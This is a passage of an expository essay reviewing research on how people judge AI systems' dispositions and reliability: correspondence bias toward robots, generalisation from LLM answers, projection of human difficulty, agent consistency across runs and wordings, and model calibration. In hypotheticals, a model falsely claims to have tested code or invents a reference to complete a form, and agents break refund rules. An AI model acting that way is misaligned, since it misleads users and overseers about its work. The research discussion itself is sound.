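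The second premise requires observers to rule out the request, hidden instructions and chance as explanations for the behaviour, and then to choose between dispositions. The Viking model's record might come from honesty in general, from a narrower caution about references, or from a habit of declining whenever a request contains the words "journal article". All three explain the record equally well. A user could help distinguish honesty from caution about references by asking the model whether it tested a program it has just written but not tested. An honest model will admit that it didn't, but a model that is only cautious about references may say that it did. Whether language models have dispositions as broad and stable as honesty is a separate question for research on the models themselves.

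People sometimes limit what they infer. Muir and Moray report in *Trust in automation. Part II* that when operators came to distrust one function of an automatic component, they also trusted its other function less, but their distrust did not spread to an independent component. The operators apparently judged each component separately. A chatbot gives its users no such boundaries because it handles references, arithmetic and medical questions in the same window, so a user could easily assume that a quality it shows in one task extends to the others.

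The third premise can fail even when the disposition is real. A well-packed glass can survive a fall and still be just as fragile. Similarly, a model may be reluctant to invent references when a curious user asks for one, but invent one to complete a form that it can't submit with the source field empty. The model is still reluctant, but something in the new setting has outweighed its reluctance. Finding out how often this happens requires evidence from new settings, not just the record of past behaviour.

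The conclusion can be less certain than any one of the premises. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that the behaviour has been consistent, 90% sure that the system has the disposition if so, and 90% sure that the disposition will operate if it exists. The chance that all three premises are true is then about 73%. If one of them is false, the model might still behave well for another reason, such as an easy request, but that would not make the argument sound.

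### Do people credit machines with dispositions too readily?

People often infer a disposition from behaviour even when they know of another explanation for it. In a 1967 experiment described by Walker and colleagues, Jones and Harris had students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro. The students thought the writer held the view in the essay even when they learned that an instructor had assigned the position. Psychologists call this tendency the correspondence bias.

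Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, ran a similar experiment with a robot. They analysed the answers of 231 American adults who watched a one-minute speech for or against legalising medical marijuana. The speaker was either a graduate assistant or Pepper, a robot with a face and a human-like upper body. Some participants read that the speaker had chosen the position, and others read that someone had assigned it. They then rated what the speaker truly believed, from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it).

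The table shows how much higher the average rating was after a speech for legalisation than after one against it. A gap of zero would mean participants inferred nothing from which side the speaker took.

| Speaker | Speaker chose the position | Someone assigned the position |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.91 | 1.31 |
| Robot | 3.29 | 3.15 |

Participants inferred beliefs from assigned speeches by both the human and the robot, but much more strongly for the robot. Overall, the side the speaker took explained 58% of the variation in the beliefs participants attributed to the robot, compared with 23% for the human. Participants were also more confident in their judgements of the robot. Whether the speaker had chosen the position made no statistically significant difference to how strongly participants inferred a belief.

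Most of the difference between the speakers came from the unpopular speech against legalisation. After it, participants gave the human an average rating of 3.89, close to the middle of the scale, and the robot 2.56. After the popular speech, the ratings were 5.52 for the human and 5.78 for the robot. People seem to have been more willing to suppose that the speaker didn't mean the unpopular message when the speaker was human.

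*Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* found that people mostly attribute human and robot behaviour to similar causes. Participants rated possible causes of the same behaviours by a human and a humanoid robot, and in 46 of 58 comparisons they found a cause equally plausible for both. Most of the differences concerned goals and dispositions. People saw the robot's negative behaviour as more intentional than the human's, and its positive behaviour as less intentional.

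Participants in the speech experiment were not obviously wrong about the robot. A person can hold one opinion and argue for another, but some participants may have thought that a robot has no private opinion behind its programming. In that case, its speech is the best available evidence of what it "believes", and their answers describe its design more than its character. However, we might expect people who thought this to choose the middle of the scale or say that they weren't confident, and on average participants did neither.

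Participants' general impression of the robot was more favourable when someone had assigned its unpopular speech than when it had supposedly chosen the speech. This difference did not appear for the human. Participants could therefore take the robot's circumstances into account when judging how likeable or competent it was, even though those circumstances barely changed what they thought it believed. The results may differ for chatbots, which usually have no body or gestures but can reply to people, unlike Pepper in the one-minute video.

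Walker and colleagues doubt that the correspondence bias is always a bias, even when observers are judging people. Observers would be wrong to infer a student's views from an assigned essay if every student complied with the assignment, but some don't. In one study Walker and colleagues cite, fewer than 70% of students complied when asked to write in favour of a controversial school policy. If opponents of a policy are more likely to refuse, an essay in its favour is some evidence that the writer supports it.

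This defence works less well for the robot. A programmed speaker can't refuse an assigned speech, so the speech should reveal less about any independent opinion it has. The stronger inference is defensible only if participants thought the robot had no independent opinion.

Walker and colleagues model the probability of an action as 1/(1 + e^(−(s + d))), where s is how strongly the situation encourages the action and d is how strongly the agent is disposed towards it. With no pressure from the situation (s = 0), an agent with d = 1 acts 73% of the time and one with d = −1 acts 27% of the time.

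The formula shows what an observer can learn when a language model declines to invent a source under an instruction. Suppose the model is equally likely to be careful (d = 1) or careless (d = −1), and the observer sees it decline once:

| Strength of the instruction (s) | Careful model declines | Careless model declines | Chance that the model is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no instruction) | 73% | 27% | 73% |
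| 1.5 | 92% | 62% | 60% |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 51% |

An observer learns almost nothing about a model from its refusals under a strong instruction, because even a careless model would nearly always refuse. Under the moderate instruction, one refusal is weak evidence that the model is careful, but ten refusals in ten independent trials raise the probability to about 98%. An observer who knows about an instruction can therefore still reasonably infer a disposition from consistent behaviour, provided that a careless model given the same instruction would sometimes fail to refuse.

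The observer can then mispredict what the model will do. With the instruction, the careful model declined to invent a source 92% of the time. In a product without the instruction, it will decline only 73% of the time, even though its disposition is the same. An observer who expects 92% has judged the model's disposition correctly but forgotten how much the instruction raised the rate.

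## How do people extend what they have seen a language model do to other tasks?

Someone who has seen a language model answer a dozen questions has to decide what other tasks to give it. They could compare how it and other models handle different requests to work out what explains its record, as in Kelley's covariation model. Most people instead judge by how closely a new task resembles the ones it has already done, which is quicker but can mislead them.

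*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 did well on some tasks and poorly on others that seemed similar, a pattern they named the "jagged technological frontier". On a task beyond that frontier, access to GPT-4 could make the consultants' work worse.

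### From one answer to a decision

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use the term "human generalization function" for how a person's belief about a model's success on one question changes after the person sees its answer to another. A user starts with a belief about how likely the model is to answer question x correctly. After seeing its answer to a different question, x′, they may revise that belief, and then they decide whether to give the model question x. A cautious user might delegate only the questions they believe the model has a more than 90% chance of answering correctly.

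These decisions affect how well the model performs in use. Let t(x) be 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, each with a weight p(x), and the model's score is the sum of p(x)t(x). When users choose the questions, the weights depend on what they believe about the model f. Its performance is then the sum of h(x|f)t(x), where h(x|f) is the share of users' questions that are x. Training the model to answer more questions correctly raises this sum directly, but it can also lower it by encouraging users to ask questions the model still gets wrong.

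Suppose a strong model correctly answers every question that a weak model does, and some others as well. The strong model can't score lower on any fixed benchmark, but Vafa and colleagues prove that it can do worse in use, when people choose which questions to give each model. If users give the strong model only a question it gets wrong and the weak model only a question it gets right, the strong model scores 0 and the weak one scores 1. Real users don't choose this badly, so the proof shows that the reversal is possible but not how often it happens.

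Their more realistic example has 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. The weak model can do only arithmetic, and its user correctly concludes this. The strong model can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. Its user sees it succeed at multivariable calculus and assumes it can do all three.

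| Model and user | Questions delegated | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, user knows its limits | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Strong model, user overestimates it | 300 | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Strong model, user knows its limits | 200 | 200 | 0 | 100% |

The user who overestimates the strong model gets 100 more right answers than the weak model's user, along with 100 wrong ones. This user would have been better off with the weak model if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, but not if wrong answers only waste a little time. A user who knew the strong model's limits would do best, however much harm a wrong answer does.

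### Which answers change people's minds?

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people generalise, using questions from 79 tasks. Fifty-seven of the tasks came from MMLU, a benchmark of questions on subjects such as law and mathematics, and 22 came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection chosen to be difficult for language models. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey didn't name the model.

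In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most pairs changed no belief, which is often sensible, since a correct answer about a sitcom is little evidence that a model can do arithmetic. To avoid collecting thousands of judgements in which no belief changed, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and showed respondents more of those pairs as the survey went on. They collected 18,972 examples. In the final test set, 43% of the pairs changed beliefs, but the researchers had aimed for about half, so this figure doesn't measure how often people generalise in everyday use.

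People's revisions were partly predictable. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, BERT identified the one that did about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule that used only whether the language model's answer was right. Wrong answers had more effect than right ones. On random pairs, BERT's predicted probability of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

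How easy a question seemed also appeared to affect what people inferred from the answer. BERT predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would do little to change people's beliefs about whether an LLM could answer a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to change them. One respondent explained a judgement by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

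Respondents misjudged some real models by relying on the similarity between problems. Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, and respondents who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identical problem, which it got wrong. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly and then got a basic arithmetic problem wrong.

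Vafa and colleagues then measured how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. If a person believes with probability b that a model will answer correctly, a right answer scores b and a wrong one scores α(1 − b). They average these scores and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1. A larger α puts more weight on wrong answers. Each value of α represents a user who delegates only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

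| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| StripedHyena Nous 7B | 0.495 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | 0.517 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.499 | 0.395 | 0.386 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

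GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. At the 99% threshold, almost all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong, so a score of 0.379 means that people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, slightly higher than for Alpaca's. This is probably because a more capable model gets more of the first questions right, and each right answer raises people's expectations for other questions, including those the model will get wrong.

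But this is weak evidence that better models do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues estimated a gap of only 0.013 between GPT-4 and Alpaca at the 99% threshold, using 500 pairs of questions, and GPT-4 still had the best score at the 90% threshold. The beliefs were BERT's predictions about survey respondents, not the beliefs of people deciding what to delegate to each model. Someone whose beliefs averaged 60% would also rarely delegate if they required 99% confidence. The scores are therefore better evidence of misplaced confidence than of the harm it does. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for newer ones.

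In a smaller comparison, respondents predicted how people and language models would do on chemistry and logic questions. The more confident respondents were that a person would answer correctly, the more often that person did. Their confidence was a less reliable guide to whether a language model would answer correctly. The way people generalise seems to work better for predicting other people than for predicting language models.

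### Projecting human difficulty

Judging ability from a few answers works well for people partly because most people find the same questions hard. Suppose you think a student is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics, and you see one answer:

| Answer | Chance for a strong student | Chance for a weak student | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, right | 95% | 75% | 56% |
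| Easy question, wrong | 5% | 25% | 17% |
| Hard question, right | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Hard question, wrong | 40% | 80% | 33% |

You learn the most about someone's ability from a mistake on an easy question or a success on a hard one. But this reasoning can mislead you about an agent for which different questions are hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people still apply it to AI. In their model, people estimate a task's difficulty for AI as λ times its difficulty for humans plus (1 − λ) times its true difficulty for AI, where λ measures how strongly they project human difficulty onto AI.

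They tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong, then gave the problems to ChatGPT 3.5. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but it failed about a fifth of the problems people found easy and about a fifth of those they found hard.

Another 1,133 participants predicted how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do on problems. For each ten-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, predictions of success fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants expected a problem's difficulty for people to matter less for ChatGPT, but it hardly affected ChatGPT's performance. They also lost more confidence in an agent after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and gained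 more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one.

When you know nothing else about a model, a reasonable first guess is that it will find the same tasks hard that people do. Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that human difficulty and model difficulty are always unrelated, and they note that their ChatGPT results came from an older model. The guess becomes a problem when people keep it despite contrary evidence, or when it leads them to reject a useful system over one strange mistake.

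Dreyfuss and Raux looked for mistakes of this second kind in answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parents advice. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and gives a useless answer. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice about where to install the seat doesn't help, but a person could easily misunderstand the question that way. Recommending baby food would be a much stranger mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real answers that parents had rated equally useless, where one answer was a more reasonable misunderstanding than the other. They then showed current or expecting parents one answer from each pair.

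The strange answers reduced trust 75% more than the reasonable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen strange answers chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only about six people (1.3%) in the first group and about 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use it, so the choice of link is better evidence than later use. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, so many of these parents turned down a good source of advice because its errors didn't look human.

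### Predicting what a model will choose

People also have to predict what a model will choose when there is no right answer, which is closer to judging someone's character than their ability. He and colleagues asked 300 American adults to make nine decisions, such as how much to bet or give away, and then to predict what an AI chatbot would choose if a busy user asked it to decide. Participants earned money for accurate predictions. The chatbot's choices came from GPT-4o, a later model from OpenAI.

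In one task, participants could give any part of 100 tokens to a stranger. They gave 27.3 on average and predicted that the AI would give 31.7, but it gave 48.9. He and colleagues score such predictions by dividing the distance from the prediction to the average human choice by the sum of that distance and the distance from the prediction to the AI's choice. The score for this task is 4.4/(4.4 + 17.2), or about 0.20. A score of 1 means people predicted the AI's choice exactly, and 0 means they predicted the average human choice. Low scores therefore indicate strong *anthropomorphic projection*, the tendency to expect AI to choose as people do. Scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across the nine tasks.

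The measure has a weakness, because it ignores the direction of differences. In a betting task, people wagered 32.0 tokens on average and predicted that the AI would wager 36.5, but it wagered only 11.8. They expected the AI to bet more than people when it bet far less, yet the score was 0.15, as if their prediction had moved slightly from the human average towards the AI's actual wager.

Participants also expected the AI to share their own preferences. On average, for every ten extra tokens a participant gave, they predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. People who were generous in other tasks also predicted larger gifts from the AI in a task they hadn't done themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers.

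In a follow-up experiment, another 300 people projected their own preferences onto other humans about as strongly as the first group had onto the AI. But on average their predictions were much more accurate, since assuming that others share your preferences leads to fewer errors when they actually do.

He and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that people who make this mistake can be worse off when AI improves. In their model, the harm from a choice is the square of its distance from the ideal choice. Suppose that a user with no time to study a problem would suffer a harm of 1 by deciding alone. An AI's choice would miss the ideal by 2.1, but the user thinks it would miss by half that. They expect a harm of 1.05², or 1.10, so they decide alone. If developers reduce the AI's miss to 1.9, the user expects a harm of 0.90 and delegates the decision, but suffers a harm of 3.61 instead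 of the 1 they would have suffered by deciding alone.

### One opinion for many tasks

People often know that a system has strengths and weaknesses but underestimate how large the differences are. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave 203 people 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI models that were about as accurate as the people on each topic, so any difference in expectations came from what participants believed about AI.

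Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to score 3.0 points higher than they did, but expected another person to score only 0.8 points higher. Those who learned the real scores after each set still expected the AI's abilities in different topics to be much more closely correlated than a person's. This kind of trust has low specificity, because people distinguish too little between a system's functions.

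This was clearest with the less accurate AIs. After one set on each topic, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics by similar amounts, even though their estimates for mathematics and video games had already been too low. The disappointing scores in other topics apparently lowered their opinion of the AI as a whole. They learned to distinguish between topics to some extent, but their estimates stayed too close to the AI's overall average.

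Holding a single opinion of a system's overall ability can lead people to use it too much or too little. The strong model in the calculus example answers about two-thirds of the 300 questions correctly. If a user applies that average to every question and delegates those with at least a 60% chance of success, they will delegate all 300 and get 100 wrong answers. If they require 80%, they will delegate none and miss 200 right answers. A separate opinion for each kind of question would avoid both mistakes.

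Trust can have such low specificity even though most pairs of questions in Vafa and colleagues' survey changed nobody's mind, because people can leave a belief unchanged without having a separate opinion of each task. Someone who already thinks a model is good at everything has little to revise when it answers one more question correctly. The studies also gave people different evidence, and a score out of 12 is a much better reason to reconsider a system's general ability than a single answer to an unrelated question.

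Distrust can spread from one system to another in the same way. Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that all chatbots invent references, and that otherwise each chatbot independently has a 20% chance of doing so. Before seeing any failure, the user should think a given chatbot is 44% likely to invent references. After seeing one chatbot do it, the user should raise that estimate to about 75% for any other chatbot. If the user were sure that the chatbots had nothing in common, the estimate for the others would stay at 20%.

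Some spread is therefore reasonable, especially between products that run on the same model. The operators of Muir and Moray's plant could see which components were separate, but someone who uses two chatbots may not know whether the same model runs both, and people call both "AI". If one fails badly, they may give up on the other, even if it would have done the job well. Trust can spread too, for instance when someone who has had good results from one company's chatbot stops checking another's. We can't tell from these studies how far either happens, because Kelly and colleagues asked each participant about only one other agent, and Vafa and colleagues didn't name the models.

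### Does experience correct these expectations?

Feedback seems to correct people's opinion of a system's overall ability faster than their opinion of its particular strengths. In Kelly and colleagues' experiment, estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly. By the end, participants still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 points out of 12 above equally accurate people. Their estimates for individual topics were further off, but each participant had seen only four scores per topic, so more feedback might have helped.

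Dreyfuss and Raux gave people more practice in a separate experiment, in which 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI. After each decision, they learned whether their choice had succeeded. Half of the problems were easy for humans, who solved 78% of them, and half were hard for humans, who solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of both kinds. Participants then chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. Giving the easy ones to humans and the hard ones to the AI would produce 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 if the AI did them all.

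For some participants, the AI had a name, its answers appeared as if someone was typing them, and the instructions described it as an agent. For the rest, it was a "black box" with no human features. At the end, 34% of participants with the human-like AI gave it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those with the black box. 55% of participants made the best choice with the human-like AI, and 73% did with the black box.

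Projection can explain why people chose the AI for everything. They saw it beat humans on hard problems, inferred that it was more capable, and expected it to be better at easy ones too. In Dreyfuss and Raux's theoretical model, someone who keeps reasoning this way never settles on using AI for only one kind of problem, however much experience they get.

Chance also makes it hard to learn that the AI is worse than humans on the easy problems. If a participant had tried humans and the AI 15 times each on those problems, the AI would have done at least as well about 30% of the time. That could explain some of the mistakes in both groups, but not the difference between them, since the success rates were the same in both. Changing how a system is presented may therefore help people learn from its record, while more practice alone may not.

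Everyday experience with generative AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. He and colleagues found no evidence that people who had used it more were better at predicting its choices, or that they projected their own preferences onto it substantially less. But people who ask a chatbot for advice rarely find out what it would have chosen in a decision they made themselves, so their experience may have taught them little about its choices.

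What people have heard about a model can also affect how they judge it after using it. In Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 162 people used one of six GPT or Claude models to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. They first read a description of the model they were supposedly about to use. The description was accurate for a third of them, while the others read about a better or worse model than the one they got.

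People who had read about a better model initially rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who had read about a worse one. The gap narrowed after they did the tasks but didn't close. The quality of their work depended on which model they had actually used, and the description did not significantly affect it.

Changes in people's ratings of the model were strongly related to whether it had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident working with it. Changes in ratings of usefulness and ease of use were almost unrelated to the quality of the finished work, and changes in ratings of intelligence were only weakly related to it, a result that was not statistically significant. But GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only modestly with those of human raters, who didn't agree much with each other either. Such noisy scores could hide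 a real link. Saying that a model exceeded your expectations is close to saying that your opinion of it has improved, so we should expect those two answers to match.

Experts can also generalize too far from a model's record. Some social scientists use language models in place of human participants after checking that the models reproduce known results. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, warn that a match in one study can't guarantee unbiased results in a related one. They cite a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A researcher who tested the models only on established effects would see a strong record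 and could easily miss how often they produce significant effects that the human studies did not find.

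## How consistent are language models across runs, wordings and versions?

People who infer a lasting quality from an AI system's good record start from the premise that the system has behaved consistently. To test this, researchers have to give a model the same task repeatedly, reword the task, and try again after the provider updates the model.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave two sets of tasks to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent, with software that let it take actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking, and showed it the results. The first set, GAIA, has 165 questions that most people can answer but take several steps, such as finding a web page, reading a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. In the second, τ-bench, the agent handles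 requests from a simulated airline customer and succeeds if it leaves the airline's database in the correct state. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

### Running the same task again

Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent on each task five times under the same conditions. They set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it. Results in those runs can still vary because of factors such as rounding, server load or, on GAIA, changes in live web pages.

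Their measure of outcome consistency starts with p, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. The variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the quotient from 1 gives the score for the task, (2p − 1)². An agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

| Successful runs out of five | p | Outcome consistency |
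|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. The score can also make an agent seem less consistent than it is. If an agent succeeds in 80% of runs, two runs have the same result 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but the score is only 0.36.

Using only five runs makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with an even chance of success should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and it will score 0.2 on average. An agent with an 80% chance will average about 0.49 instead of 0.36. This narrows the gaps between agents but usually doesn't change their order.

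Outcome consistency separates agents that an ordinary accuracy score treats as equal. Suppose one agent always succeeds at the same 90% of tasks, and another has a 90% chance of success at every task, with each run independent of the others:

| | Same 90% of tasks every time | 90% chance at every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Tasks done at least once in eight runs | 90% | Almost 100% |
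| Tasks done in all eight runs | 90% | 43% |

Success at least once in eight runs shows what an agent can do, but success in all eight is closer to what an airline needs, because an agent that approves a refund on three attempts out of five will treat identical customers differently. An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent runs will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight, but it will succeed in all eight only about 43% of the time.

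All 15 models had low outcome consistency, and the newest did not reliably do better than older ones on both sets of tasks. Agents often failed at tasks they had shown they could do.

Even when the outcome is the same, the agent may reach it differently. Rabanser and colleagues compared how often each type of action occurred in different runs and, separately, the order of the actions. Suppose an agent searches, reads, edits and tests in one run, and reads, searches, edits and tests in the next. The frequencies match exactly, so the score for frequency is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes in a list of four, so the score for order is 0.5. To some extent, all the agents were more consistent in the types of action they chose than in the order they took them. A reviewer who approves the steps an agent took in one run therefore can't assume that it will take the same steps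 in the next.

Costs also varied between runs, especially on GAIA. The score for cost consistency is e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of the cost divided by its average. If one run costs $1 and another costs $3, the average is $2, the standard deviation is $1, and the score is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

### Why smaller models can be more consistent

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs differ more.

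The formula may also explain part of this result. A small model that fails a hard task every time scores 1 for consistency, while a larger model that solves it half the time scores 0, although the larger model is more useful. As a model's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, and it returns to 0.64 only when the success rate reaches 90%. On GAIA, some models were more consistent on harder questions, and Rabanser and colleagues think this is probably because the models failed those questions every time.

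The temperature setting also complicates the comparison. Providers don't let users set it for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, so these models ran on their default settings. Some of their variation may come from random sampling that the experimenters had switched off for other models. Reasoning models were still more reliable overall, though not significantly more consistent on τ-bench.

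Improving models may not be enough to make them consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that developers keep moving on to harder ones. The formula also implies that a model learning a task has to pass through the range where its results vary most.

### The same request in other words

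To test sensitivity to wording, Rabanser and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write five versions of each task the way people type, with abbreviations, typos and unfinished sentences, while keeping all the information. They then divided each agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals, and capped the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

They used the same ratio to measure the effect of technical problems. In one test, tools had a 20% chance of failing. In another, data arrived in a different format, for example with dates written another way. Most agents handled both well, but they varied a great deal in how sensitive they were to wording, such as a casually phrased request.

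The newest models were modestly better at handling new wordings. With reworded tasks, most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because τ-bench's airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading can't change its behavior much. On GAIA, the same misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and every later step then builds on the mistake.

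An agent can score high even if rephrasing a request often changes the result. If it solves one half of the tasks in their original wording and only the other half after rewording, its accuracy stays the same and it scores the maximum of 1, even though rewording changed the result on every task. The ratio is useful to a company that wants to know whether its overall success rate will fall when customers phrase requests in their own words, but it is much less informative for an individual customer.

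### Can models forecast their own success?

Users could tolerate inconsistent results if the agent warned them which ones were likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues call this "predictability", a narrower meaning than usual, since it covers only whether the agent's own confidence predicts its success, not whether an observer can predict it. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

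An agent's confidence can be accurate on average without being useful. Suppose two agents each get 70% of their tasks right. Agent X reports 70% confidence on every task. Agent Y reports 95% on the tasks it gets right and 30% on those it gets wrong.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate, after grouping tasks with similar confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Rabanser and colleagues' version of the Brier score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. X is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers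 to check, whereas Y's user can check every answer with a confidence rating below 50%.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, although every agent's confidence was still far above its success rate on τ-bench. Discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures, has improved less. On GAIA it was modest for most models, but it hasn't improved noticeably and has worsened in some of the newest. On τ-bench it has generally improved, but it started so low that for most models, keeping only the most confident results was no better than keeping results at random.

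Some of the overconfidence that agents appeared to show on τ-bench came from errors in the benchmark. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found noticeably better calibration on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set of 50.

An agent that can predict failure before it starts a task would be even more useful, because by the time it finishes, it may already have taken an action such as issuing a refund. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the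 Claude family.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for solving a programming task and costing $1 for failing. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half. A model that accepted every contract would therefore break even on average, while one that accepted only those it could solve would make 50 cents per contract offered.

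Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective as its failures accumulated, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half. Its profits rose even though it had become no better at telling which tasks it could do. It had some ability to do this from the start, and it used that ability by turning down the contracts it was least sure of. GPT-4.1 went on accepting almost as many contracts as before and made roughly nothing. All the models were still overconfident after nine contracts. Their decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the errors in those estimates cost them money.

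Working on a task didn't reliably improve models' estimates of their own success either. In another experiment, ten models worked on longer programming problems and estimated their chance of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the beginning. An agent's confidence halfway through a job is therefore weak evidence that the job is going well.

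### What improved, and what variation is good for

Besides calibration, Rabanser and colleagues found the clearest improvement in compliance, which is how often an agent follows rules such as verifying a customer's identity. The newest models broke the rules much less often on τ-bench. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Run-to-run consistency and discrimination barely improved over the same two years. Developers may be training models for calibration and compliance but not for consistency or discrimination, though Rabanser and colleagues can't confirm this because the companies don't disclose how they train their models.

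The results come from two sets of tasks, each run with one design of agent software, and might differ with other software. GPT-4o, which makes mistakes, judged whether agents had broken the rules. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in use, because a model sometimes performs best at a higher temperature.

Consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who asks for ten ideas for a birthday party and then asks again wants different ideas the second time. An agent that varies its approach may also get past an obstacle that would stop one with a fixed routine. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can ignore any measure that doesn't suit their purpose. This reply is convincing for the order of an agent's actions, which often doesn't matter to the user, but less so for outcomes. Customers don't want a refund to depend on chance, and someone planning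 a party wants every list of ideas to be usable.

### Are errors on harder tasks more random?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is systematic and how much varies from run to run. They split error into bias, which is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance, which is how much single runs scatter around that average:

error = bias² + variance

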